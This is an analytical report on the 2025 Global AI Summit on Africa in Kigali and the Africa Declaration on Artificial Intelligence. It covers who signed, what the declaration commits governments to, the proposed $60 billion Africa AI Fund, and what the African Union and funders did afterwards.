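# The 2025 Kigali Summit and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence

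## What happened in Kigali in April 2025, and which governments signed?

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence sets out how African governments intend to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Fifty-two governments signed it, along with two organisations, the African Union and Smart Africa. It is dated 4 April 2025, the second and last day of the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda. The signatories promised to work together on training, data, computing and regulation, announced a $60 billion fund and endorsed a new advisory council. *A is for Africa*, a commentary by the law firm Deneys, puts the declaration's length at five pages, including the French version.

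### The organisers

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, and its executive body is the African Union Commission. In July 2024, the AU adopted an AI policy for the whole continent. The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) treats AI as a means to the goals of Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. Smart Africa is a separate alliance of African governments, companies and other partners that works on digital policy. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs its board.

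Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) and the country's Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted the summit in collaboration with the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). C4IR Rwanda is a technology policy centre set up in 2020 after an agreement between Rwanda and the Forum, and is one of 24 such centres worldwide, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*. It was the first African member of the Forum's network, according to the United Nations Development Programme's brief *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026).

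Rwanda had been planning the meeting for more than a year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) published a statement that C4IR Rwanda would host a high-level AI summit towards the end of that year. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation, wanted it to align African countries on risks and opportunities and ultimately to "devise a unified strategy for AI in Africa" (ITWeb Africa, *Rwanda advocates for AI governance*, 2024). By August the organisers had settled on 8 and 9 October, allAfrica reported, but the summit did not take place until the following April. By then the AU had its own continental strategy, so there was less need for one from Kigali. The signatories described their declaration as aligned with the AU's strategy.

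Rwanda attracts less technology and venture capital money than Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda, as *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* (Onukwue, 2025) pointed out just before the summit. It was therefore not the obvious host on economic grounds, but its government wanted the role. Rwanda had published its AI policy in 2022, ahead of Nigeria and South Africa, and had spent years trying to attract both start-ups and large foreign companies. The summit was also promoted in Washington. On 6 April 2025 the US Justice Department received copies of the summit's web page and of a newspaper report about it from Yorktown Solutions, a firm distributing them for the Rwanda Development Board.

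The Kigali summit followed three international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The signatories refer to the outcomes of all three in the declaration's preamble, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At Kigali, African governments were to begin working out their own positions. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, who attended, said in African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* that the G7 countries could hold only so many summits before somebody asked about the rest of the world.

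### The two days

The organisers chose the theme "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend". A demographic dividend is the extra growth an economy can gain when the working-age share of its population rises. Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa* reports that over 60% of Africans are under 25, and that by 2035 more young people will enter the workforce each year in Africa than in the rest of the world combined. Africa will gain the dividend only if those people find work, and it is unclear whether AI helps with that. Onukwue mentioned bank chatbots that were already automating customer service jobs on the continent.

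On the first morning Crystal Rugege, the managing director of C4IR Rwanda, welcomed the delegates, and Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, gave the keynote. The published programme also had remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. For the main session the organisers put Kagame on stage with:

- Faure Gnassingbé, then president of Togo
- Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chairperson of the African Union Commission
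- Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary
- Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency
- Strive Masiyiwa, founder of Cassava Technologies, which had just announced a computing project with the chipmaker Nvidia

Smaller sessions in the afternoon dealt with data, national planning, health, farming and young innovators.

In the opening session, Kagame said Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player", and that this required building infrastructure, training its people and promoting inclusive AI, according to Ochieng's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025), written for the UN Development Programme. He also said Africa's capacity for innovation and creativity could be a competitive advantage, according to Bantu Gazette's *Africa's Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*. Bogdan-Martin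 similarly spoke of developing countries using AI to leapfrog barriers, according to the ITU's *Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025).

Some of the forecasts of AI's economic effect on Africa are doubtful. C4IR Rwanda advertised the main session with a forecast that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. Onukwue cited an estimate in which $2.9 trillion is Africa's total annual output after AI raises it by 3%, which implies a gain of less than $100 billion a year. He also cited a Google projection of $30 billion by 2030 for sub-Saharan Africa alone.

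Chinasa Okolo, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, spoke at the summit. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, she came across a report that called AI "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". In *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025), she called this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems, and noted that the companies promoting it hoped to sell to African governments. Menzi Ndhlovu, a political and economic analyst in Cape Town, asked in *African Business* whether Africa could focus on AI while it still lacked adequate telephone and electricity networks.

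Estimates of attendance differ by a factor of two. Ochieng gave more than 1,000 participants and Okolo almost 2,000. C4IR Rwanda claimed over 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities, including more than 1,000 from abroad and more than 400 students and young innovators. Ochieng's figure may count only the foreign delegates, or it may be the forecast, since Onukwue was already using it the day before the opening. About 2,000 seems the best estimate, because Okolo was there and gave a figure close to the organisers'.

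The absences from the summit may matter more than the attendance. Okolo noticed few AU staff apart from Youssouf and Mataboge, and an absence of prominent funders, particularly the development agencies of European and North American governments. She attributed this to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though that is one attendee's inference. Darlington Akogo, the founder of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs, however, thought the summit had succeeded in attracting development funds, and he met venture capitalists who were looking for deals.

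### How the text came about

Rugege unveiled the declaration at the end of the summit, The New Times reported in *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit* (Etyang, 2025) reports that Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and Qhala facilitated the work on it, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. Etyang describes Qhala as a technology company founded in 2019 that had also contributed to the national AI strategies of Kenya and Nigeria. She calls the declaration the joint effort of more than 50 countries, but her article follows Qhala's own presentation closely and does not cover drafts or negotiations.

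In the preamble, the signatories align themselves with the Continental AI Strategy, the AU's data policy framework and its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, Smart Africa's AI blueprint and the UN's Global Digital Compact. A government that had already accepted these earlier documents would have found little in the declaration to object to, which may help explain why so many signed.

It is less clear how they signed. The closing formula refers to "ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect", but the published list names only countries, not the people who signed or their offices. Onukwue expected cabinet officials from only about 20 African countries. Etyang counted over 20 African leaders at the launch, including ministers and AU officials as well as presidents. So about thirty governments must have signed through less senior representatives or outside the ceremony.

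### Who signed

The list that AI Expo Africa reproduces, with credit to C4IR Rwanda, has 54 entries: the AU, Smart Africa and 52 states. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, gives the same breakdown. The states are grouped below by the AU's five regions.

| AU region | Signed | Did not sign |
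|---|---|---|
| North (6 of 7) | Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Tunisia | Sahrawi Republic |
| West (15 of 15) | Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo | – |
| Central (8 of 9) | Burundi, Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
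| East (13 of 14) | Comoros, Djibouti, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Rwanda, Seychelles, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Uganda | Tanzania |
| Southern (10 of 10) | Angola, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia, Zimbabwe | – |

Some sources give incorrect totals. DDG's *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AU, Smart Africa and 54 states, but it seems to count the two organisations twice, since the total of 54 already includes them. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, wrote that all 55 AU members had endorsed the text, but three of them did not sign. He may have assumed that the AU's signature covered its members, although the states signed separately. Okolo's count of 49 states is too low.

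The declaration does not explain the three missing signatures. The conflict with Rwanda is an obvious possible explanation for the Congolese one, but Okolo, who discussed that conflict at some length, connected it with the missing funders and not with the signature. The organisers expected Tanzania to attend, since they listed its education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the speakers. Other governments signed despite political trouble. Sudan was in the middle of a civil war, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had recently left ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc.

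### The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub

The most concrete agreement of the two days was between Rwanda and the Gates Foundation. On 4 April Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, signed a memorandum of understanding to create the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. The foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years. C4IR Rwanda would host the hub, which would find AI tools that had already worked on a small scale and spread them, starting with health care, agriculture and education. The ministry said talks were under way about similar hubs in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria (Sugira, 2025, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*).

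Six months later the hub had more money but had not begun work. Yves Iradukunda, minister of state in the ICT ministry, told Rwandan senators in October 2025 that funding had reached $17.5 million and that implementation would start in 2026, with the first applications running that year. Part of the budget would go to local start-ups. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) described five planned projects:

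- remote medical consultations, with automated triage and advice in Kinyarwanda, the national language
- forecasts of demand and prices for Rwanda Medical Supply, to prevent shortages of medicines
- ultrasound tools that let nurses and midwives with little training estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot dangerous ones, with results in under ten minutes
- farming advice by WhatsApp, text message and voice call
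- automatic marking of English and mathematics tests in the first five primary grades, from photographs of the answer sheets

There is little evidence of what followed. The New Times' *Rwanda to co-chair AI session at Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi* (2026) still describes the hub in the future tense. When Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, the same newspaper listed the projects his foundation funds there, and allAfrica republished the list as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Its entry on the hub covers the signing and the pledge but does not mention a tool in use. It also gives the old sum of $7.5 million, which may have been repeated from the 2025 announcement. Iradukunda's higher figure is more specific, since he presented it to senators as an increase on the original pledge. The list also includes Horizon 1000, a separate $50 million programme of the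 foundation and OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, with a pilot in Rwanda.

Senegal and the Gates Foundation launched one of the planned sister hubs in Dakar in November 2026, also to move AI from pilot projects into use (Whitehead, 2026, *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar*).

### A second summit

Rugege ended the Kigali meeting by telling the delegates, "let's ensure that next time we meet, we are reporting on progress." In August 2025 Okolo wrote that the organisers were preparing a second meeting. As of early December 2026, they appear not to have held it or announced a date.

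Two later events gave African leaders other occasions to discuss AI, but neither was a second edition of the Kigali summit. In November 2025, Kagame sat on a panel at the Transform Africa Summit, Smart Africa's conference, in Conakry, Guinea. Sugira's *One year later, Africa's AI drive shifts toward execution* includes a photograph of the panel. In 2026, Rwanda was due to co-chair an AI session at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi.

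## What does the declaration commit governments to, and what has been carried out?

The body of the declaration consists of three principles, three objectives and seven groups of commitments. The principles are that AI should benefit all African communities and reflect the continent's priorities, that safeguards must prevent harm, and that governments should work with one another and with companies to build African capabilities. The objectives are to make African economies more competitive through AI, to make Africa a world leader in ethical and inclusive AI, and to foster responsible development and governance of the technology. Almost any government could agree to these, but the commitments are more specific. The table lists them in order, from the text that AI Expo Africa reproduces.

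| Subject | Main promises | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | AI teaching for young people at all levels, new university curricula, stronger PhD programmes, public courses on AI's benefits and risks | "we shall develop" |
| Talent | An African AI Scientific Panel | "we endorse" |
| Data | A framework for African open datasets and open AI models; common standards for data formats, exchange and encryption | "we shall establish", "we shall develop" |
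| Computing | Sovereign compute for all regions; affordable access for universities, research centres and start-ups; regional data centres on a continental high-speed network | "we shall ensure", "we shall establish" |
| Markets | Regional hubs to incubate and scale AI companies; "Africa-first" procurement; sandboxes and research centres | "we shall establish", "we shall adopt" |
| Investment | The $60 billion Africa AI Fund | "will be established" |
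| Governance | National AI policies in line with the Continental AI Strategy; a platform for sharing knowledge; cooperation on cross-border data flows | "we shall support", "we support", "we will promote" |
| Institutional cooperation | The Africa AI Council | "we endorse" |

Sovereign compute means computing capacity for AI that is located in Africa and under African control. The regional data centres are to offer high-performance computing, in which many processors work together as one machine. Training a large AI model requires this. The declaration does not specify how many centres there should be, where they would go or who would own them. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, which the declaration does not address beyond expressing a wish for a minimal carbon footprint.

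The signatories promise open datasets in health care, agriculture, education and climate adaptation, and they promise to safeguard African data so that its use leads to "equitable benefits". These promises can conflict, because anyone can use an open dataset, including a foreign company that trains a model on it and sells the model to African customers. Governments could address this with licences that require commercial users to give something in return, but the declaration does not discuss such licences.

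"Africa-first" procurement would mean that governments favour African suppliers when buying AI. For this to help companies grow across borders, a Kenyan ministry would have to treat a Ghanaian supplier much like a Kenyan one. It is also unclear which products would count as African. Many African start-ups build on American or Chinese models, and the signatories do not say whether products built this way would qualify.

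A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules. The signatories want one under the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the AU's project for a single African market. That would be harder to run than a national sandbox, because the regulators of every country taking part would have to agree on which rules to relax.

### Legal force

The declaration is probably not a treaty. An agreement between states is binding in international law if they meant it to be, whatever they call it. The declaration's closing formula resembles a treaty's, but the text lacks the usual provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes. By contrast, the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which the preamble cites, went through ratification and binds the states that ratified it. A government that ignored the Kigali text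 would be breaking only a political promise.

The declaration's verbs show how far the signatories were willing to go. Where they write "we shall", they say they will act themselves. Where they write "we support", they express approval but leave open who will do the work, and where they write "we endorse", they approve a body that someone else will create. They use "we shall" ten times, mostly about data, computing and markets, and use more cautious wording on governance.

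The declaration uses firmer language for regional data centres than for national AI policies, even though the data centres would be harder to deliver. Any government can write an AI policy by itself at modest cost, while a network of data centres would take years of joint work and a lot of money. Perhaps the firm language was easy to accept because "we" refers to 52 governments together, so no particular government has broken its word if nobody builds a data centre in Central Africa.

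The declaration sets no deadlines, contributions from individual countries, reporting duties or penalties. Steve Mbego of CIO Africa called it bold and comprehensive but also "very, very fluffy in parts" (quoted in lcbackerblog, *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, 2025).

African governments have made more specific commitments on agriculture than those in the Kigali declaration. According to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026), governments undertook in Maputo in 2003 to spend at least 10% of their national budgets on farming and to reach 6% annual growth in the sector. In Malabo in 2014 they added measurable targets for 2025 and a review every two years. Such targets do not guarantee results, but they allow the AU to track progress. Its scorecard on nutrition, where it also tracks targets,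 showed that most member states were going to miss those set for 2025. The Kigali declaration has no targets that a similar scorecard could track.

### AI risk and the scientific panel

The declaration addresses the dangers of AI mainly in one of its three principles. That principle calls for safeguards to prevent harm and to protect privacy, ethics, transparency and explainability (people's ability to find out why a system produced a given result), but it does not assign anyone to provide them. The declaration also addresses risk in its promise of public courses, a line on cybersecurity for data centres and its plan for a scientific panel.

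The declaration does not mention testing advanced models before companies release them or governments buy them. It also omits reporting of serious incidents, liability for harm and military uses. Yet the preamble refers to the outcomes of the Bletchley Park summit, where governments including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had called on the developers of the most capable models to test them for safety. The omission of testing may reflect how little influence African governments had over those developers, nearly all of which were American or Chinese. But governments also buy AI systems and could ask for test results first, and the clause on procurement would have been a natural place to say so.

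The signatories' main idea for learning more about risk was the African AI Scientific Panel, made up of experts from Africa and the diaspora. The panel would press for research on AI's risks, opportunities and social and economic effects in Africa, to build a body of knowledge for policymakers. The signatories did not settle who would appoint the members, how many there would be or who would pay for their work.

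The panel does not seem to exist. As of early December 2026 there is no sign of members, meetings or publications, though this is fairly weak evidence because a small group could have been appointed without much publicity.

The African panel has not been set up, and it is easy to confuse with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the UN panel in August 2025, and it has 40 members, according to the United Nations. It originated in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, not in Kigali. The UN panel may also have made an African one seem less urgent. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for evidence on AI, including on safety and testing, to be assessed region by region, and it recommends that the UN panel lead the work. The risks it lists include job losses and the displacement of indigenous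 knowledge, because the most advanced models include too little from African languages and cultures. The signatories intended their own panel to address similar questions.

### What the African Union did next

The AU's heads of state and government held their first ordinary session after Kigali on 14 and 15 February 2026. None of their 41 decisions mentions the declaration, the Africa AI Fund or the Africa AI Council, although several of them are about AI. Among other things, the African Union leaders:

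- made the "AI for Africa Conference" an annual event, after South Africa had convened the first one in Cape Town in autumn 2025 while it chaired the G20
- asked the African Union Commission for a roadmap on AI and digital public infrastructure, covering skills, data governance, computing and the most useful public applications
- told AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, to finish its draft guidelines for responsible AI
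- endorsed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health
- asked for early-warning systems for conflict that use AI and space technology

The roadmap would address many of the same topics as the declaration, but the leaders linked their AI work to the Continental AI Strategy and South Africa's G20 presidency, not to the Kigali summit.

They probably left the declaration out because the AU already had its own AI strategy and its own agencies working on it, and saw no need for a second framework. At the same session they endorsed declarations from a conference on colonial crimes in Algiers, a summit on infrastructure finance in Luanda and the Pan-African Congress in Lomé, so they do not avoid texts from other meetings. They also praised Kagame's work on health financing and thanked Rwanda for hosting the African Medicines Agency, which suggests they were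 not shunning the country. AU ministers may have discussed the declaration at other meetings, but it would probably appear here if it had become central to AU policy.

Two months later, the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, adopted a communiqué on AI, governance, peace and security (Digital Policy Alert, *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The council had already set up its own advisory group on AI.

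The AU's own plans may also be slow to produce results. According to the February decisions, member states pay for only 24% of the AU's programme budget, although they agreed in 2015 to cover 75%. The Commission will therefore probably need outside money to carry out whatever goes into the roadmap.

### Computing, data, training and national policies

The best-known computing project belongs to Cassava Technologies, whose founder spoke at the summit. In March 2025 the company announced that it would install Nvidia's AI chips in a South African data centre by June, and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It is unclear how much of the project is running as of December 2026. Cassava made its plan before the governments signed the declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused it.

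Even if completed, Cassava's project would fall short of the capacity for every region that the signatories promised. Its list contains five of the continent's larger economies and no country in Central Africa. Companies build where they expect customers, so governments that want data centres elsewhere would probably have to subsidise them.

More money may come from the United Arab Emirates, which announced a $1 billion "AI for development" initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. It is meant to pay for AI infrastructure and services across Africa. The AU leaders welcomed it and urged member states to make sure it served their priorities in education, health care and climate adaptation. They did not link it to the Kigali declaration either. The initiative would add computing capacity in Africa, but that capacity is less certain to be under African control.

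Governments have made more progress on data through trade law. The AfCFTA's Protocol on Digital Trade includes commitments on data protection and cross-border data transfers. In February 2026, African Union leaders urged states to ratify it by the end of the year and asked for annual progress reports from 2027. The protocol legally binds governments that ratify it, unlike the Kigali declaration. The leaders also urged states to sign a data-sharing agreement with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which could make it easier to combine health data from different countries. But their decisions do not mention the continental framework for open datasets and open models.

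On talent, AUDA-NEPAD has been training officials in AI policy and regulation, and the leaders asked it to continue. They also welcomed an educational technology plan that runs to 2030 and includes digital training for teachers. Neither provides the stronger PhD programmes or the continent-wide AI curriculum that the signatories promised. The leaders again did not mention the declaration when they discussed this work.

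The Gates Foundation's AI scaling hubs in Rwanda and Senegal come closest to the regional hubs promised in the declaration. But the foundation and Rwanda signed their agreement on the same day as the declaration, so they must have negotiated it beforehand.

The declaration's influence on national AI policies is the hardest to trace. Several important policies predate the summit, including Rwanda's and the new strategies that Egypt and Kenya published in the first three months of 2025. Later policies are hard to attribute to the declaration because its signatories promised to follow the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU had adopted nine months before the summit. A government that now writes a policy in line with that strategy is keeping its Kigali promise, but it might well have written the same policy without the summit. Only a policy that took up something specific to the declaration,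 such as "Africa-first" procurement, would be good evidence of influence.

### Whether AI should come first

Some critics doubt that governments should give AI such priority. In *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, written for the UN Development Programme days after the summit, Maxwell Gomera (2025) quoted a proverb: "We hear the bees but do not see the honey." He meant that Africans recognise what AI could do but struggle to get any immediate benefit from it.

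In her Brookings article, Okolo described hearing a prediction at the summit that artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by the end of 2025. She also heard of an intention to build a large language model for every African language, which she considered infeasible because there was too little data and infrastructure. She worried that such hype would distract governments from basic development. Her doubts about the technology are somewhat outdated, since models have improved a great deal since August 2025, but better models still do little for clinics without electricity or an internet connection.

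Spending on AI and spending on basic infrastructure partly overlap, as Okolo herself pointed out. Countries that want to take part in AI research have to invest in power, telecommunications and education, and people will benefit from those even if the AI boom ends. How widely they benefit depends on what gets built, since a stronger grid or a new fibre line serves whole towns, while a data centre with its own generators may serve only its customers. The signatories promised a high-speed network and better teaching but did not mention power.

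Okolo also recommended techniques that need less infrastructure in the first place:

- small language models that people can use on their phones
- edge computing, in which a device runs the model itself instead of sending data to a distant server
- federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data
- quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware

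Governments could support all of these without waiting for regional data centres. The signatories chose to emphasise large shared facilities, which researchers will need to train big models of their own, but which will take much longer to benefit farmers and nurses. Okolo also feared that pushing to make Africa a major force in AI would favour the larger and richer countries over the smaller ones, and Cassava's choice of locations suggests that she had reason to.

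The main reply to the critics is that a common position is useful even before anyone builds anything. Okolo regarded the declaration as the continent's first cohesive agreement on AI. According to lcbackerblog, it might give African states enough room to develop AI in their own way without domination by larger powers, each of which offers help with its own agenda in mind. This argument has some merit, because 52 governments that agreed on what to ask for would have much more bargaining power with Nvidia or OpenAI than a single small country has.

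So far there is little sign that governments have used the declaration. In February 2026, ten months after 52 member states signed a common text in Kigali, AU leaders asked the advisory group on AI to speed up work on a "Common African Position" on AI and its effects on peace, security, democracy and development, in consultation with all member states.

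## What has become of the $60 billion Africa AI Fund?

As of early December 2026, twenty months after the summit, the Africa AI Fund appears to have no manager, no contributors and no money. The signatories gave it two sentences in the declaration. They wrote that a $60 billion fund "will be established" from public, private and philanthropic capital, and they listed four uses for it:

- developing and expanding AI infrastructure
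- helping African AI companies grow
- training people to work in AI
- strengthening AI research within Africa

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence does not specify who would set up the Fund, or whether the $60 billion would be a single pool under one manager or a running total of separate investments by many investors. A running total would be much easier to reach, because governments could count projects that companies had already planned, such as Cassava's data centres. The Declaration mentions "catalytic investment", which usually means money that accepts more risk or a lower return so that ordinary investors will follow. This suggests the signatories expected most of the $60 billion to come from others.

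During the summit, Rwanda's ICT minister, Ingabire, said she hoped for a fund through which African countries and their partners would commit to finding money for computing, talent and energy, allAfrica reported. The final text does not list energy among the fund's four uses, though the drafters may have considered it part of AI infrastructure.

### A pledge or an ambition?

Several outlets reported the Fund as though governments had promised the money. *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, which Owili wrote for Kenya's public broadcaster, reported that countries had made a deal to mobilise at least $60 billion. Werner wrote in his headline that African leaders had pledged the fund, and Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025) reported that those attending had "committed to" it. African Business reported that a resolution had established the fund, but there is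 no sign of any resolution other than the declaration itself.

The organisers were more cautious. Rugege, who unveiled the declaration, spoke of "ambitions to raise" $60 billion, according to The New Times. ITWeb's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* was also accurate, reporting only that the Fund was "set to be established". No government seems to have said how much it would pay.

Some goals have also been wrongly attributed to the Fund. An analysis that allAfrica published after the summit said the Fund aimed to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. But a report from the summit itself had given the same two numbers, alongside the doubtful estimate of $2.9 trillion, as forecasts of what AI as a whole could do for Africa.

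Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the $60 billion, although a Moroccan government representative said in May 2025 that the Fund had been costed, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The figure may simply be a round number that sounded serious. Owili pointed out that the European Commission had presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI two months before the summit. A much smaller African figure might have looked unambitious beside it.

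### Does the Fund exist?

Web searches for the Fund by name turn up no legal entity, manager, contributor or committed money. They could have missed private talks or a small preparatory office, but raising $60 billion would require approaching many governments, banks and foundations, which would be hard to do unnoticed for long. AU leaders also did not mention the Fund in their February 2026 decisions.

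News Ghana came to a similar conclusion in January 2026, when it described the Fund as "largely on paper". That is probably correct, but the article is not very reliable. It lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the signatories, and it calls the structure of the Africa AI Council unclear, although Smart Africa had already named the members. It also says that the Council oversees the Fund. The signatories did not give the Council that role, though it does have a working group on investment.

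The article's timeline is also doubtful. It quotes a Senegalese official as saying in May 2025 that there would be nothing concrete before the next AU summit, and adds that this summit had since "come and gone". But AU leaders did not hold their next ordinary session until a month after the article appeared. The writer may have meant a smaller meeting. No other source seems to confirm what the Senegalese and Moroccan officials said, so their remarks are weak evidence about what governments were planning.

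### How large is $60 billion?

An equal split of the $60 billion would give each of the 52 signing states about $1.15 billion, more than São Tomé and Príncipe produces in a year. Africa Is a Country noted that the whole sum is almost as large as the 2024 output of Uganda, Africa's thirteenth-largest economy.

The signatories intended governments to pay for only part of the fund. If governments supplied a tenth, their average share would fall to about $115 million, which many of them could probably manage over several years. The other $54 billion would have to come from companies, lenders and foundations. Reaching $60 billion would take 8,000 pledges the size of the Gates Foundation's original one for the Rwandan scaling hub.

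Even modest contributions would be difficult for some governments. Public debt across Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress (struggling to repay what they owed) or at high risk of it. News Ghana attributes these figures to the African Development Bank but does not name the report. If they are right, more than a third of African countries would find it very hard to borrow for the Fund, and any cash they put in would compete with spending on schools and clinics.

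African AI companies could not absorb nearly $60 billion. They raised at least $170 million in 2025, according to Launch Base Africa's *The 90% Collapse* (2026), which counts publicly disclosed deals. The Fund's target is roughly 350 times that. Most of the money would therefore have to go into data centres, networks and power supply, whatever the intended balance between the four uses. Chido Munyati, the World Economic Forum's head of Africa, told the summit that energy alone would require about $400 billion of investment by 2050, allAfrica reported.

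### Funding for African AI start-ups

Private funding has fallen sharply since the summit. African AI start-ups disclosed raising about $16 million in the first half of 2026. Launch Base Africa calls this a fall of more than 90%, even when annualised, but that figure compares six months with twelve. Doubling the half-year total gives $32 million, about 81% less than in 2025.

The number of deals has held up better than the article implies. It counts around 14 rounds in the first half of 2026 and at least 28 companies that raised money in all of 2025, so the pace was about the same. But the average deal shrank from about $6 million to a little over $1 million, and a single medical diagnostics company, AI Diagnostics, accounted for $4.75 million of the 2026 total. These totals leave out undisclosed deals, so the real sums are somewhat higher.

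Launch Base Africa gives two main reasons for the decline. American venture capital firms, which had made the largest investments, turned back to their home market, where AI start-ups raised $220 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, raised $65 billion in one funding round, more than the target for the Africa AI Fund. Meanwhile, development finance institutions, the state-backed investors that might have filled the gap, moved from buying shares in young companies to lending against physical assets such as electric buses and solar plants. A fund manager in Johannesburg asked why anyone would risk money on a start-up without revenue when secured loans on a bus fleet return 6–8%.

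The shift towards lending is bad for start-ups, but it might help the Fund finance data centres. A data centre is a physical asset, and one with long-term customers could offer lenders the steady payments they want. Universities and training programmes have less to offer such lenders, so grants would have to cover most of the Fund's work on research and skills.

AU commissioner Mataboge said at a meeting in Addis Ababa in December 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received more than 83% of Africa's start-up funding in the first quarter of that year. If the Fund only added public money to deals that private investors had chosen, the other 48 signatories would receive little of that money.

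One sign of renewed interest came in November 2026, when the Nairobi venture firm Enza Capital launched a fund for African AI start-ups and businesses that use AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Enza Capital Launches Dedicated AI Africa Fund*). The firm had not disclosed any new AI investment in the first half of the year. It did not disclose the fund's size, and it does not plan to back frontier models, the most advanced and expensive kind. The same month, the African Development Bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

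### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank has its own programme with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They launched it at the Nairobi AI Forum on 9 and 10 February 2026 and aim to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035. The bank's announcement, reposted by eTrade for all as *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), set a target of 40 million jobs.

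A UNDP delegation visited the bank's headquarters in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", as UNDP (2026) put it. The bank described the visit in much the same way in its own statement, published as allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026). The two organisations plan to start with five countries, which UNDP does not name, and to reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they intend to:

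1. analyse where AI could raise productivity
2. find public and private projects and prepare them until they are ready for financing
3. bring governments, investors and regional economic bodies together to pay for them

The second step is perhaps the most useful, because a bank needs a project with a budget, an owner and a way to repay the loan, rather than a general wish for better farming advice. UNDP's examples include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders and systems that help local clinic staff make decisions.

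The $10 billion is still a target, though. UNDP writes of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, which would include money from others, and does not say how much either organisation will contribute. It invites governments, development lenders, private investors and philanthropies to join.

The forecasts for the initiative are also hard to believe. By October the jobs forecast had fallen from 40 million to 25 million without explanation, and UNDP wrote only that the initiative could contribute to those jobs. Even 25 million jobs would mean just $400 of investment per job, so most would have to come from AI's wider effect on African economies, which would depend on much more than this programme.

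In *Africa's $10 billion AI bet*, Mdlokovana (2026) welcomed the initiative but doubted whether the money would be long-term capital or would disappear when political interest faded. He also worried that it would go to the four countries that already attract most of the investment. He did point to one concrete offer that is small next to $10 billion but usable: computing time for 130 African innovators through Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre.

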